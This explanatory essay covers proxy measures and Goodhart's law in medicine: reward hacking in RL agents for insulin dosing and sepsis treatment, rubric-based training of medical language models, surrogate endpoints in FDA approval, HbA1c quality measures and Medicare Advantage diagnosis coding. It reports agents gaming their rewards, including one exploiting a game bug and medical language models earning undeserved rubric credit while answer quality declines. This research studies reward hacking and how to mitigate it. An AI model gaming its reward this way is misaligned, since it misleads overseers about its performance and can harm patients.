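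The proxy was a measure of glycaemic risk, which reflects the chance of acute hypoglycaemia. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, roughly three months' supply at 45 units a day.

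The larger networks protected the patient better, so it is odd to call this a failure. Pan and colleagues chose cost as the true reward because a patient with little money might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. Their result shows that a more capable agent can do better on one measure and worse on another, but it is not evidence that such agents harm patients.

The glucose experiment was one of nine. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size. For example, larger networks rewarded for average traffic speed stopped a car on a slip road so that it never slowed traffic on the motorway. The glucose policies changed without such a sudden shift. In most environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even after training, so a positive correlation did not guarantee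 a good policy.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same kind of glucose simulation but reverses the roles. The true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same set-up and describes the proxy as the cost of insulin and hospital visits.

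Their definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, meaning a way of acting that the designers already find acceptable. For glucose, they trained a program to imitate a standard insulin controller. A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$, trained on the proxy, earns less true reward than the base policy:

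$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R),$$

where $R$ is the true reward and $J$ is the average reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible stand-ins. A policy that improves on the base policy only slightly is disappointing, but it does not count as reward hacking.

In the glucose simulation, the correlation held for the base policy but broke down when an agent optimised the proxy. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the trained agent produces glucose levels that are rare under the base policy.

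Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for producing situations that are rare under the base policy. Let $\mu_\pi$ describe how often a policy produces each combination of state and action, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\text{base}})},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi-\mu_{\text{base}})^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}}.$$

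Dividing by $\mu_{\text{base}}$ penalizes a change more when it affects a rare situation. Suppose we sort every moment into two categories, very high glucose and everything else. If a new policy raises the share of time at very high glucose from 40 to 50 percent, the square root is about 0.2. If it raises the share from 1 to 11 percent, also a 10-point increase, the square root is about 1.0, so the penalty is about five times as large.

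Developers of language models more often penalise unusual actions, which works poorly here because small changes add up. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than usual every five minutes never does anything that looks unusual, but the patient's glucose can still drift far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the loss of true reward for each training method, in thousands of points, so lower is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

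| Policy | Loss on the health measure |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | 599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual actions | 74.8 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unusual combinations of state and action | 47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | 43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone produced a loss about eight times that of the base policy. With the penalty on combinations of state and action, the agent achieved 86 percent of the improvement possible with the true reward.

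These results somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, and the table reports the one with the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that easily would not need a proxy. Their theory suggests setting $\lambda=\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the proxy under the base policy and $r$ is its correlation with the true reward, but estimating $r$ also requires some measurements of the true reward.

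The method also depends on a good base policy. A program that stayed close to cardiologists' practice in 1988 would have kept giving encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors.

### What a simulator can tell us about patients

In a simulation, researchers can train one agent on the proxy and an identical one on the true reward, then measure how much worse the simulated patients do under the first. They can repeat this with larger networks without changing anything about the patients, and they can let a dangerous policy run to the end because nobody gets hurt. The CAST investigators had to stop two drugs as soon as they saw the extra deaths, and the auditors of the cost algorithm could not reassign the same places to different patients and observe the results.

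A simulation can show only the harms its designers modelled. The FDA-approved diabetes simulator has 300 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, and the version in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) has 30. These patients differ in traits such as insulin sensitivity and how quickly the stomach empties. A model of glucose and insulin could not produce the unexplained cardiovascular deaths in the ACCORD trial, so an agent that lowered glucose very aggressively might look safe in simulation.

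An agent can also exploit mistakes in the simulator. In a video game that Pan and colleagues used, some agents found a bug that froze their plane at the start of the level while the game continued, and earned reward for staying alive without shooting. A medical simulator might contain a less noticeable error, such as a drug effect that keeps growing at doses nobody has tested.

Simulations also cannot show how often proxies fail in practice, because researchers choose the proxies and often choose ones they expect to fail. Simulations are most useful for finding out how a proxy could fail and for testing a remedy before anyone tries it on patients.

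### Two rewards for treating sepsis

Many researchers train sepsis treatment policies on hospital records instead of a simulator. The agent typically decides how much intravenous fluid to give and what dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Its state is a summary of the patient's measurements, and it learns from the treatments doctors gave and what happened afterwards.

The most direct reward is survival. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a reward of 100 points if the patient is alive 90 days after sepsis begins. It presents this reward as simpler and less prone to misspecification than one based on organ failure, but harder to learn from. A patient may receive dozens of doses before the agent gets its one reward, which doesn't show which doses helped.

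*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) therefore adds smaller rewards along the way. It uses the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The reward for moving from one time step to the next is

$$r=C_0\,\mathbb 1(\text{SOFA unchanged and above }0)+C_1\,\Delta\text{SOFA}+C_2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate}),$$

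where $\Delta$ means the change since the last step, $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $\tanh$ limits the effect of large changes. According to *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), which uses the same design, the usual values are $C_0=-0.025$, $C_1=-0.125$ and $C_2=-2$. The agent also gains 15 points if the patient is discharged and loses 15 if the patient dies.

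With these coefficients, a fall of 1 in lactate earns about 1.5 points, assuming lactate is in the usual units (mmol/L). The SOFA score would have to fall by 12, half its range, to earn as much. An agent trained on this reward therefore gains far more from a small improvement in lactate than from the recovery of a failing organ.

The total reward also depends on how a patient's measurements change along the way. Suppose lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four, while the SOFA score stays the same. Both measures end where they started, but the agent has gained about 4 points, because $\tanh$ limits the penalty for the sudden rise and gives nearly full credit for each small fall. The 2017 paper kept these rewards small so that they would not outweigh survival, but four such cycles would be worth more than the 15 points for a discharge.

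A policy is unlikely to make a patient's lactate bounce up and down like this. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a more practical weakness in the SOFA score, which is that its cardiovascular part depends on the dose of vasopressor. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so the dose is a reasonable sign of illness when doctors set it. But an agent that controls the dose can improve the score by giving less of the drug, even if the patient still needs it.

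A reward based on survival would not have this loophole. Still, the weaknesses in the proxy reward's design do not show that patients would do worse under a policy trained on it. Researchers would need a reliable way to evaluate the policy to find that out.

### Judging a policy that nobody has tried

Researchers cannot simply let an untested policy treat people with sepsis, so they estimate its results from patients whom doctors treated. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight is

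$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where the numerator is the chance that the new policy would choose the action the doctor took at step $t$, and the denominator is the chance that a doctor would choose it.

If the new policy recommends one specific dose at each step, a patient's weight is zero unless the doctor gave the recommended dose every time. Suppose treatment involves 20 decisions and doctors agree with the policy 70 percent of the time, independently at each step. Only about 8 in 10,000 patients would receive the recommended dose at every step, so a hospital database with thousands of patients might contain almost no information about the policy.

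*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four modern versions of this method on sepsis records and reported that all of them were unreliable for the purpose. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), attributes this to infrequent rewards and large differences between the learned policies and what physicians do. The second problem is especially awkward because policies that differ greatly from current practice most need testing.

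The estimates can also make a terrible policy look good. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* gives the example of an agent that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so they get weights near zero and most of the deaths contribute almost nothing to the estimate.

In an invented example, doctors treat 800 moderately ill patients, of whom 40 die, and 200 critically ill patients, of whom 100 die. Overall survival is 86 percent. A new policy treats the moderately ill patients as the doctors did and gives the critically ill patients no treatment. An evaluation that averages only over patients whose actual treatment matched the policy would include just the moderately ill and estimate survival at 95 percent. If researchers chose among policies by this estimate, they would favor policies that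 differ from the doctors' treatment of patients who died, because those deaths would be left out.

The method also requires researchers to estimate the probability that a doctor would choose each treatment. That estimate may be wrong if doctors acted on something that isn't in the record, such as how the patient looked. As a safeguard, some sepsis researchers have limited how far the learned policy can move from what clinicians do. This makes the estimate of the policy's performance less uncertain, but it also limits how much the policy could improve on current care.

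### Medical language models trained on checklists

A language model that answers medical questions usually gets no information about whether the person recovered. Developers can instead write a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer to each question should contain. A second language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria the answer meets. The reward is usually the share of available points:

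$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is the number of points for that criterion. (Some rubrics also subtract points for things an answer should avoid.)

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical questions and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. When the training judge was weak, the model increasingly earned points it didn't deserve. At first, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the criteria the judge had newly credited, and by the end of training, 65 percent. Often the answer met only part of a criterion, or the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated.

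With a stronger judge, the panel rejected only 15 to 21 percent of new credits, and this share did not grow. But better marking did not produce better answers overall. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when it did not.

The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding the presence of content. In a sample of rubrics, 90.2 percent of the weight went to things an answer should include, and only 8.6 percent to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. This imbalance may arise because it is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the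 ways it could go wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, one of which is telling the person to go to hospital immediately. An answer that omits this advice but meets eight other criteria scores 80 percent, while a short answer that gives it and meets three others scores 40 percent. In the paper's test, just naming a relevant item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9.

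The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters and measured the coverage and appropriateness of its answers to a public set of medical questions. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
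|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up separately | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up separately, with answers 42 percent shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups that also fail for serious errors, such as delaying urgent care | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Ordinary rubric training raised coverage by about 5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in a long answer. Length alone does not explain the decline in appropriateness, because shorter answers did hardly any better.

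Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that adding up the points caused part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could also be right, because a rubric with no criterion about needless tests cannot penalise them, however its points are combined. Even the best version in the table scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, but the untrained model's cautious answers missed most of the detailed requirements.

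Both papers used language models, not clinicians, to judge the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts tend to agree with one another, but they did not test the panel's overall preferences in the same way. They also trained each version of their model only once, so part of the difference between versions could be due to chance. The other paper repeated its training three times and found the same decline each time. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on added points, one in 66 percent of comparisons and the other in 94 percent. The judges disagreed about whether the model trained on rewritten groups was better than the untrained one.

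## Drug approval, quality payments and diagnosis coding

Companies, doctors and insurers can read the scoring rule in advance and plan around it, whereas a model in training reaches high-scoring answers by trial and error. Planning around the rule is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Some of them cheat and many only do what the rule rewards, but patients can lose out either way.

### Accelerated approval and bevacizumab

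In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can sell such a drug once it has shown an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. The company must normally then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails or the company never completes it.

In February 2008 the FDA gave accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer that had spread. The drug blocks the growth of blood vessels that feed tumours. In the trial behind the decision, women who took it with paclitaxel, a chemotherapy drug, typically went 11.8 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 5.9 months on paclitaxel alone, but they did not clearly live longer.

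In two further trials that combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy, the drug delayed progression by only about one to three months. Across all three trials, median survival was 26.7 months with the drug and 26.4 without it. Some patients had severe high blood pressure, bleeding or holes in the gut wall. The FDA revoked the breast cancer approval in November 2011 but left the drug on the market for other cancers.

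The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) uses bevacizumab in breast cancer to illustrate a surrogate with little validity. The first trial was also part of the problem, since even the effect on the surrogate was much smaller in later trials. Genentech, the manufacturer, argued that the benefit might depend on the accompanying chemotherapy and proposed another trial with paclitaxel. European regulators continued to allow bevacizumab with paclitaxel.

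### Late confirmatory trials and the 2022 reforms

Once a drug is on sale, its manufacturer has little financial reason to finish the confirmatory trial quickly, because sales continue in the meantime and a bad result could end them. In 2022 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported that 104 drug applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had passed its original completion date.

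A company that wants a quick answer can still struggle to recruit patients for a trial, because those who can get the drug from their own doctor may refuse to risk a placebo. The dates alone therefore don't show whether a late trial is due to stalling or to slow recruitment.

The FDA could also be slow to act after a trial failed. In 2011 it approved Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, because fewer treated women gave birth before 37 weeks. A larger trial in 2019 found no benefit to babies, but the manufacturer resisted withdrawal, and the FDA did not revoke the approval until April 2023.

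In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require companies to start a confirmatory trial before accelerated approval. The same law requires progress reports every six months and sets out a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab shows the advantage of starting the trial early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in January 2023 because it removed amyloid plaque, and converted this to traditional approval in July, after a trial already under way found slower decline in treated patients. The difference was 0.45 points on an 18-point scale, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it.

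Aducanumab removed amyloid. The FDA approved it in 2021, although several large trials of other treatments had shown that clearing amyloid did not reliably slow cognitive decline. Medicare restricted coverage, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug.

The best data on confirmatory trials come from cancer drugs. In 2024, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still awaiting a decision. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. The FDA had often accepted another surrogate, progression-free survival, as confirmation. Some of the other drugs may still prolong life, because trials can miss a survival benefit when patients switch treatments.

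In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, because it slightly increased levels of the protein dystrophin. The agency's scientific staff and an advisory committee had recommended against approval. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the FDA then approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate, although no completed study had confirmed a clinical benefit. In November 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, announced that a trial of two of the later drugs had missed its main goal.

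### The dispute over surrogates in regulation

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants more and better surrogates because shorter trials bring drugs to patients sooner and encourage companies to develop them. Companies file patents years before approval, so each year of testing shortens the time they can sell a drug without competition. They routinely pay more than $100 million for a voucher that shortens the FDA's review by four to six months.

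The Institute for Progress also cites a 2015 comparison of cancers, which found that the FDA relied on surrogates in 92 percent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 percent for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112 percent more private research spending. The same research estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner would raise investment by 7 to 23 percent. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so surrogates may not explain the whole gap. More spending also doesn't necessarily mean more benefit to patients, because companies may invest where a surrogate is easy to improve.

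The case for surrogates is stronger in prevention. According to *From Survival to Significance*, the Duke Clinical Research Institute's summary of an October 2025 expert meeting, trials of preventive treatments may need decades of follow-up to show a clinical benefit. If regulators required such follow-up, companies might never test some useful drugs.

Critics argue that the FDA accepts surrogates too easily and rarely reconsiders them. FAS complains that companies treat the agency's published table of surrogates as a list of accepted measures, regardless of the evidence for each one. Companies that design trials around a listed surrogate are following the rules, but they have little reason to pay for research that might discredit a surrogate their own drugs depend on. FAS therefore wants public agencies to do this research and the FDA to re-evaluate the table every year, removing surrogates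 that fail.

Both sides object to the way the FDA treats old and new surrogates. In 2013, researchers began the process of formally qualifying bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials. The FDA did not approve it until December 2025, even though earlier trials had collected the data. Only four other surrogates were then moving through the programme. Companies can keep using older surrogates that nobody has checked to the same standard. The experts at the Duke meeting found a similar inconsistency between specialties. Slower loss of kidney function strongly predicts fewer kidney failures across trials, yet the FDA accepts it as a surrogate only in some settings. Cancer researchers widely use progression-free survival, although its association with survival is weaker.

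The disagreement is mainly about what to do before anyone knows whether a surrogate predicts benefit to patients. If it does, people die waiting for a longer trial, but if it doesn't, early approval lets them take a toxic or useless drug and perhaps miss a better one. Which risk matters more depends on how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, and whether a confirmatory trial will finish. Starting that trial before approval reduces the harm from a wrong decision without making every patient wait for the result.

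### HbA1c thresholds in doctors' performance measures

Health systems also use surrogates to judge doctors. Around 2006 the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which sets widely used American quality measures, began to measure the share of a health plan's diabetic patients with an HbA1c below 7 percent. A single threshold like this gives doctors odd incentives, because they can improve the score by lowering a patient's HbA1c from 7.1 to 6.9 percent but not by lowering it from 11 to 8 percent, which probably does far more good.

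The threshold can also discourage doctors from reducing treatment. Suppose a frail 85-year-old on insulin has an HbA1c of 6.3 percent and has begun having episodes of low blood glucose. Stopping the insulin could be the safest choice, but if the patient's HbA1c then rose to 7.6 percent, the doctor's record would show a failure instead of a success.

After intensive treatment increased deaths in ACCORD, NCQA restricted the 7 percent measure to younger patients without heart disease or certain other serious conditions, and added a looser threshold of 8 percent. In Britain, general practices earned money for patients at or below about 7.5 percent. Britain lowered the threshold to 7 percent in April 2009, more than a year after the ACCORD investigators stopped intensive treatment, and returned it to 7.5 percent in 2011. Since 2019, practices in England have had a separate threshold of about 9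 percent for patients with moderate or severe frailty.

Many older Americans with diabetes were receiving treatment that seemed too intensive. Kasia Lipska and her colleagues examined national survey data from 2001 to 2010 on 1,288 people with diabetes aged 65 or over. HbA1c was below 7 percent in 63 percent of the healthiest group and 56 percent of those in the poorest health. Of all the people with HbA1c below 7 percent, more than half were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, the drugs most likely to cause hypoglycaemia.

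Records from the US veterans' health system show the same problem in people at particular risk. In 2009, about 206,000 veterans taking insulin or a sulfonylurea were 75 or older or had kidney disease or dementia. Half had an HbA1c below 7 percent, and 11 percent were below 6 percent. In a later study of veterans aged 70 or over, doctors reduced treatment for only 27 percent of those whose HbA1c was below 6 percent.

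This evidence does not prove that performance measures caused the overtreatment. In Lipska's data, the share of older people below 7 percent did not clearly change over the decade, although NCQA introduced its measure midway through. Professional guidelines had recommended 7 percent for years. A doctor might keep a patient below that level to earn a bonus, to follow a guideline, or because the treatment seemed to be working, and researchers cannot tell which from an HbA1c reading.

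A second measure can offset some of the incentive. In 2023 NCQA introduced one that counts emergency visits for hypoglycaemia among older patients with diabetes. A health plan that pushes patients' glucose too low may now do worse on that measure, but only if those patients go to an emergency department.

### Payment for recorded illness in Medicare Advantage

In 2025, 55 percent of eligible Medicare beneficiaries were in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays more for members who are likely to need more care, so insurers have less reason to avoid sick people. It estimates each member's expected cost with a risk score based on age, sex, recorded diagnoses and a few other facts.

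MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, gives an example from the 2022 formula in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). An insurer would have received $8,010 a year for an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, and $11,630 if it also recorded vascular disease. Doctors have little reason to write down every condition in traditional Medicare, which mostly pays them for procedures. Coding intensity is the resulting difference in risk scores between Medicare Advantage members and similar people in traditional Medicare.

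By law, CMS reduces all Medicare Advantage scores by at least 5.9 percent to allow for this, and it has never chosen a larger reduction. MedPAC projects that scores in 2026 are about 10 percent too high before the reduction. Afterwards, they are still about 4 percent too high:

$$1.10\times(1-0.059)\approx1.04.$$

| Year | Coding intensity before the reduction | Extra payments after the reduction |
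|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17% | $38 billion |
| 2024 | 14% | $33 billion |
| 2025 (projected) | 12% | $28 billion |
| 2026 (projected) | 10% | $22 billion |

The decline since 2023 is mostly due to V28, a new formula that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. It dropped some diagnoses that Medicare Advantage insurers recorded unusually often and reduced the payment for others. For example, the insurers that coded most heavily had reported diabetes with acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare did for similar people. CMS responded by paying the same amount for diabetes with or without complications. Insurers now gain nothing by exaggerating its severity, but they also no longer receive more for people whose diabetes really is worse.

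MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for less than a third of this excess. MedPAC attributes $57 billion to favourable selection, meaning that the people who join tend to cost less than their risk scores predict. An insurer can benefit from this even if it records no extra diagnoses.

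Insurers find extra diagnoses by having nurses or assistants search medical charts for conditions missing from doctors' claims. Some use artificial intelligence to pick the charts most likely to bring in money. They also arrange health risk assessments, which are questionnaires or check-ups that sometimes take place at home. MedPAC calculates that diagnoses found only through these two methods, with no other record of care for the condition that year, brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023.

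The money also affects competition. In a hypothetical example, MedPAC compares three insurers that cover identical patients at identical cost. An ordinary insurer with a quality rating of 3.5 stars out of 5 gets $15 per member per month for extra benefits such as dental care. A five-star insurer gets $49, and a 3.5-star insurer that records more diagnoses gets $52. Members may get better benefits from the insurer that records more diagnoses than from the one with the best rating. Scott Sarran, a MedPAC commissioner quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, said this creates "irresistible incentives to play the game".

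### Fuller records, exaggeration and fraud

An insurer that records more diagnoses may be correcting an incomplete record. If a doctor forgot to list a patient's heart failure, adding it after a chart review makes the record more accurate. MedPAC accepts that fuller documentation and fraud both contribute to coding intensity, and says the available data are often insufficient to distinguish them.

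Two studies suggest that the extra diagnoses do not reflect extra illness. In one, patients' risk scores rose by 25 percent within two years of their family doctors joining practices owned by large companies, but the patients did not use more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions did not rise. The other study used laboratory tests and medical records and found that chronic kidney disease and obesity were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. But in insurers' payment data, stage 3 kidney disease appeared 56 percent more often and obesity 96 percent more often.

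Even these findings do not establish fraud, because traditional Medicare's records may leave out many people with mild kidney disease. Government auditors instead check whether the patient's medical record supports each diagnosis, and their results can be higher or lower than the estimate of coding intensity.

| | Doctors in traditional Medicare would also have recorded it | Doctors in traditional Medicare would not have recorded it |
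|---|---|---|
| The medical record supports the diagnosis | Neither an audit error nor coding intensity | Coding intensity only |
| The medical record does not support it | Audit error only | Both |

CMS estimates that 5.7 percent of Medicare Advantage payments in 2026, or $23.9 billion, were improper. That is close to the $22 billion from coding intensity, but the two figures measure different things and overlap by an unknown amount. *Medicare Program Integrity*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, notes that improper payments include paperwork errors and are not a measure of fraud. Proving fraud requires evidence of what people knew, such as internal messages showing that an insurer kept submitting diagnoses it had found to be wrong.

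The size of coding intensity is also disputed. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), from an industry-backed group called the Better Medicare Alliance, cites a CMS staff estimate of only 1.5 to 2 percent. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) explains that the CMS staff estimated what would have remained in 2022 if V28 had already been in force, while MedPAC's 4 percent is for 2026. Coding intensity tends to grow over time, so both estimates could be right. MedPAC's method also assumes that people of the same age, sex and circumstances are equally ill in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare. If Medicare Advantage members were really sicker, the method would count their extra illness as coding.

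### Changes to the formula and how insurers may respond

From 2027, CMS will no longer pay for diagnoses that come from a chart review unless the insurer links them to a particular visit, with an exception for people who switch insurers. According to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), this will lower payments by about 1.5 percent. CMS also expects the underlying trend to raise risk scores by 2.5 percent that year, which would more than cancel the saving. It had also proposed recalculating the formula with newer data, but did not adopt that change so that insurers would have more time to adjust to V28.

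Insurers can respond by linking more of their chart reviews to visits. KFF found that a third of the diagnoses added by chart reviews in 2022 were unlinked, so most would still count under the new rule. Brookings (2026) warns that if insurers recapture most of the excluded diagnoses in this way, CMS will need a larger across-the-board reduction. Such a reduction would be unfair to insurers that do not code heavily, and about 16 percent of members were in organisations whose coding intensity in 2024 was already below the amount CMS deducts.

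Stricter audits would target unsupported diagnoses instead. In an early round, CMS audited 37 contracts but recovered just $13.7 million, because it reclaimed money only for the 7,437 people whose records it had checked. In November 2026 it proposed to apply the error rate found in a sample to the whole contract, for payments going back to 2018. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026) reports that a federal court had struck down an earlier version of this rule on procedural grounds. The change would make false diagnoses much more expensive for insurers, but it would not affect accurate ones that doctors in traditional Medicare would not have recorded.

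CMS is also reconsidering how it pays for quality. Bonuses based on Star Ratings, its quality scores for insurers, will cost about $16 billion in 2026, and MedPAC says patients cannot learn much from the ratings about the care they can expect. McDermott Will & Schulte's *A Tale Of Two Quality Programs* (2026) describes another proposal from November 2026, which would cut the ratings to 15 measures and test a different system in 12 states from 2029. CMS would also test new risk-scoring methods in those states.

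### A diagnosis count as a training label

In the audit of the cost algorithm, the number of chronic conditions was a fairer label than spending. That may no longer be true if insurers earn more for each condition they record, because the gap between a patient's count and their actual need would then depend partly on how hard their insurer looks for diagnoses.

Suppose two insurers each have 1,000 members, and the two groups are equally ill. In each group, 100 people have at least five recorded conditions and 150 have four. The second insurer then reviews its charts and records one more condition for 50 of the people with four. If a care programme accepts everyone with at least five recorded conditions, it will take 100 people from the first insurer and 150 from the second. An algorithm trained to predict the number of recorded conditions would learn to favour the second insurer's members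 if its inputs revealed who insured them.

The programme would make this mistake even if all 50 added conditions were real, because the first insurer's members have similar conditions that nobody recorded. Honest coding can therefore distort a ranking as much as fraud does. Removing false diagnoses would not fix this, so developers would need records that are equally complete for both groups, or a measure of illness that does not affect payment.

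This incentive affects laboratory results and prescriptions less, though that could change if CMS adds them to the payment formula, as some policy experts suggest. For now, developers can check a model against them by following people who change insurers. If a person's predicted illness rises sharply after the switch while test results and prescriptions stay the same, the model has probably learned the new insurer's coding habits.
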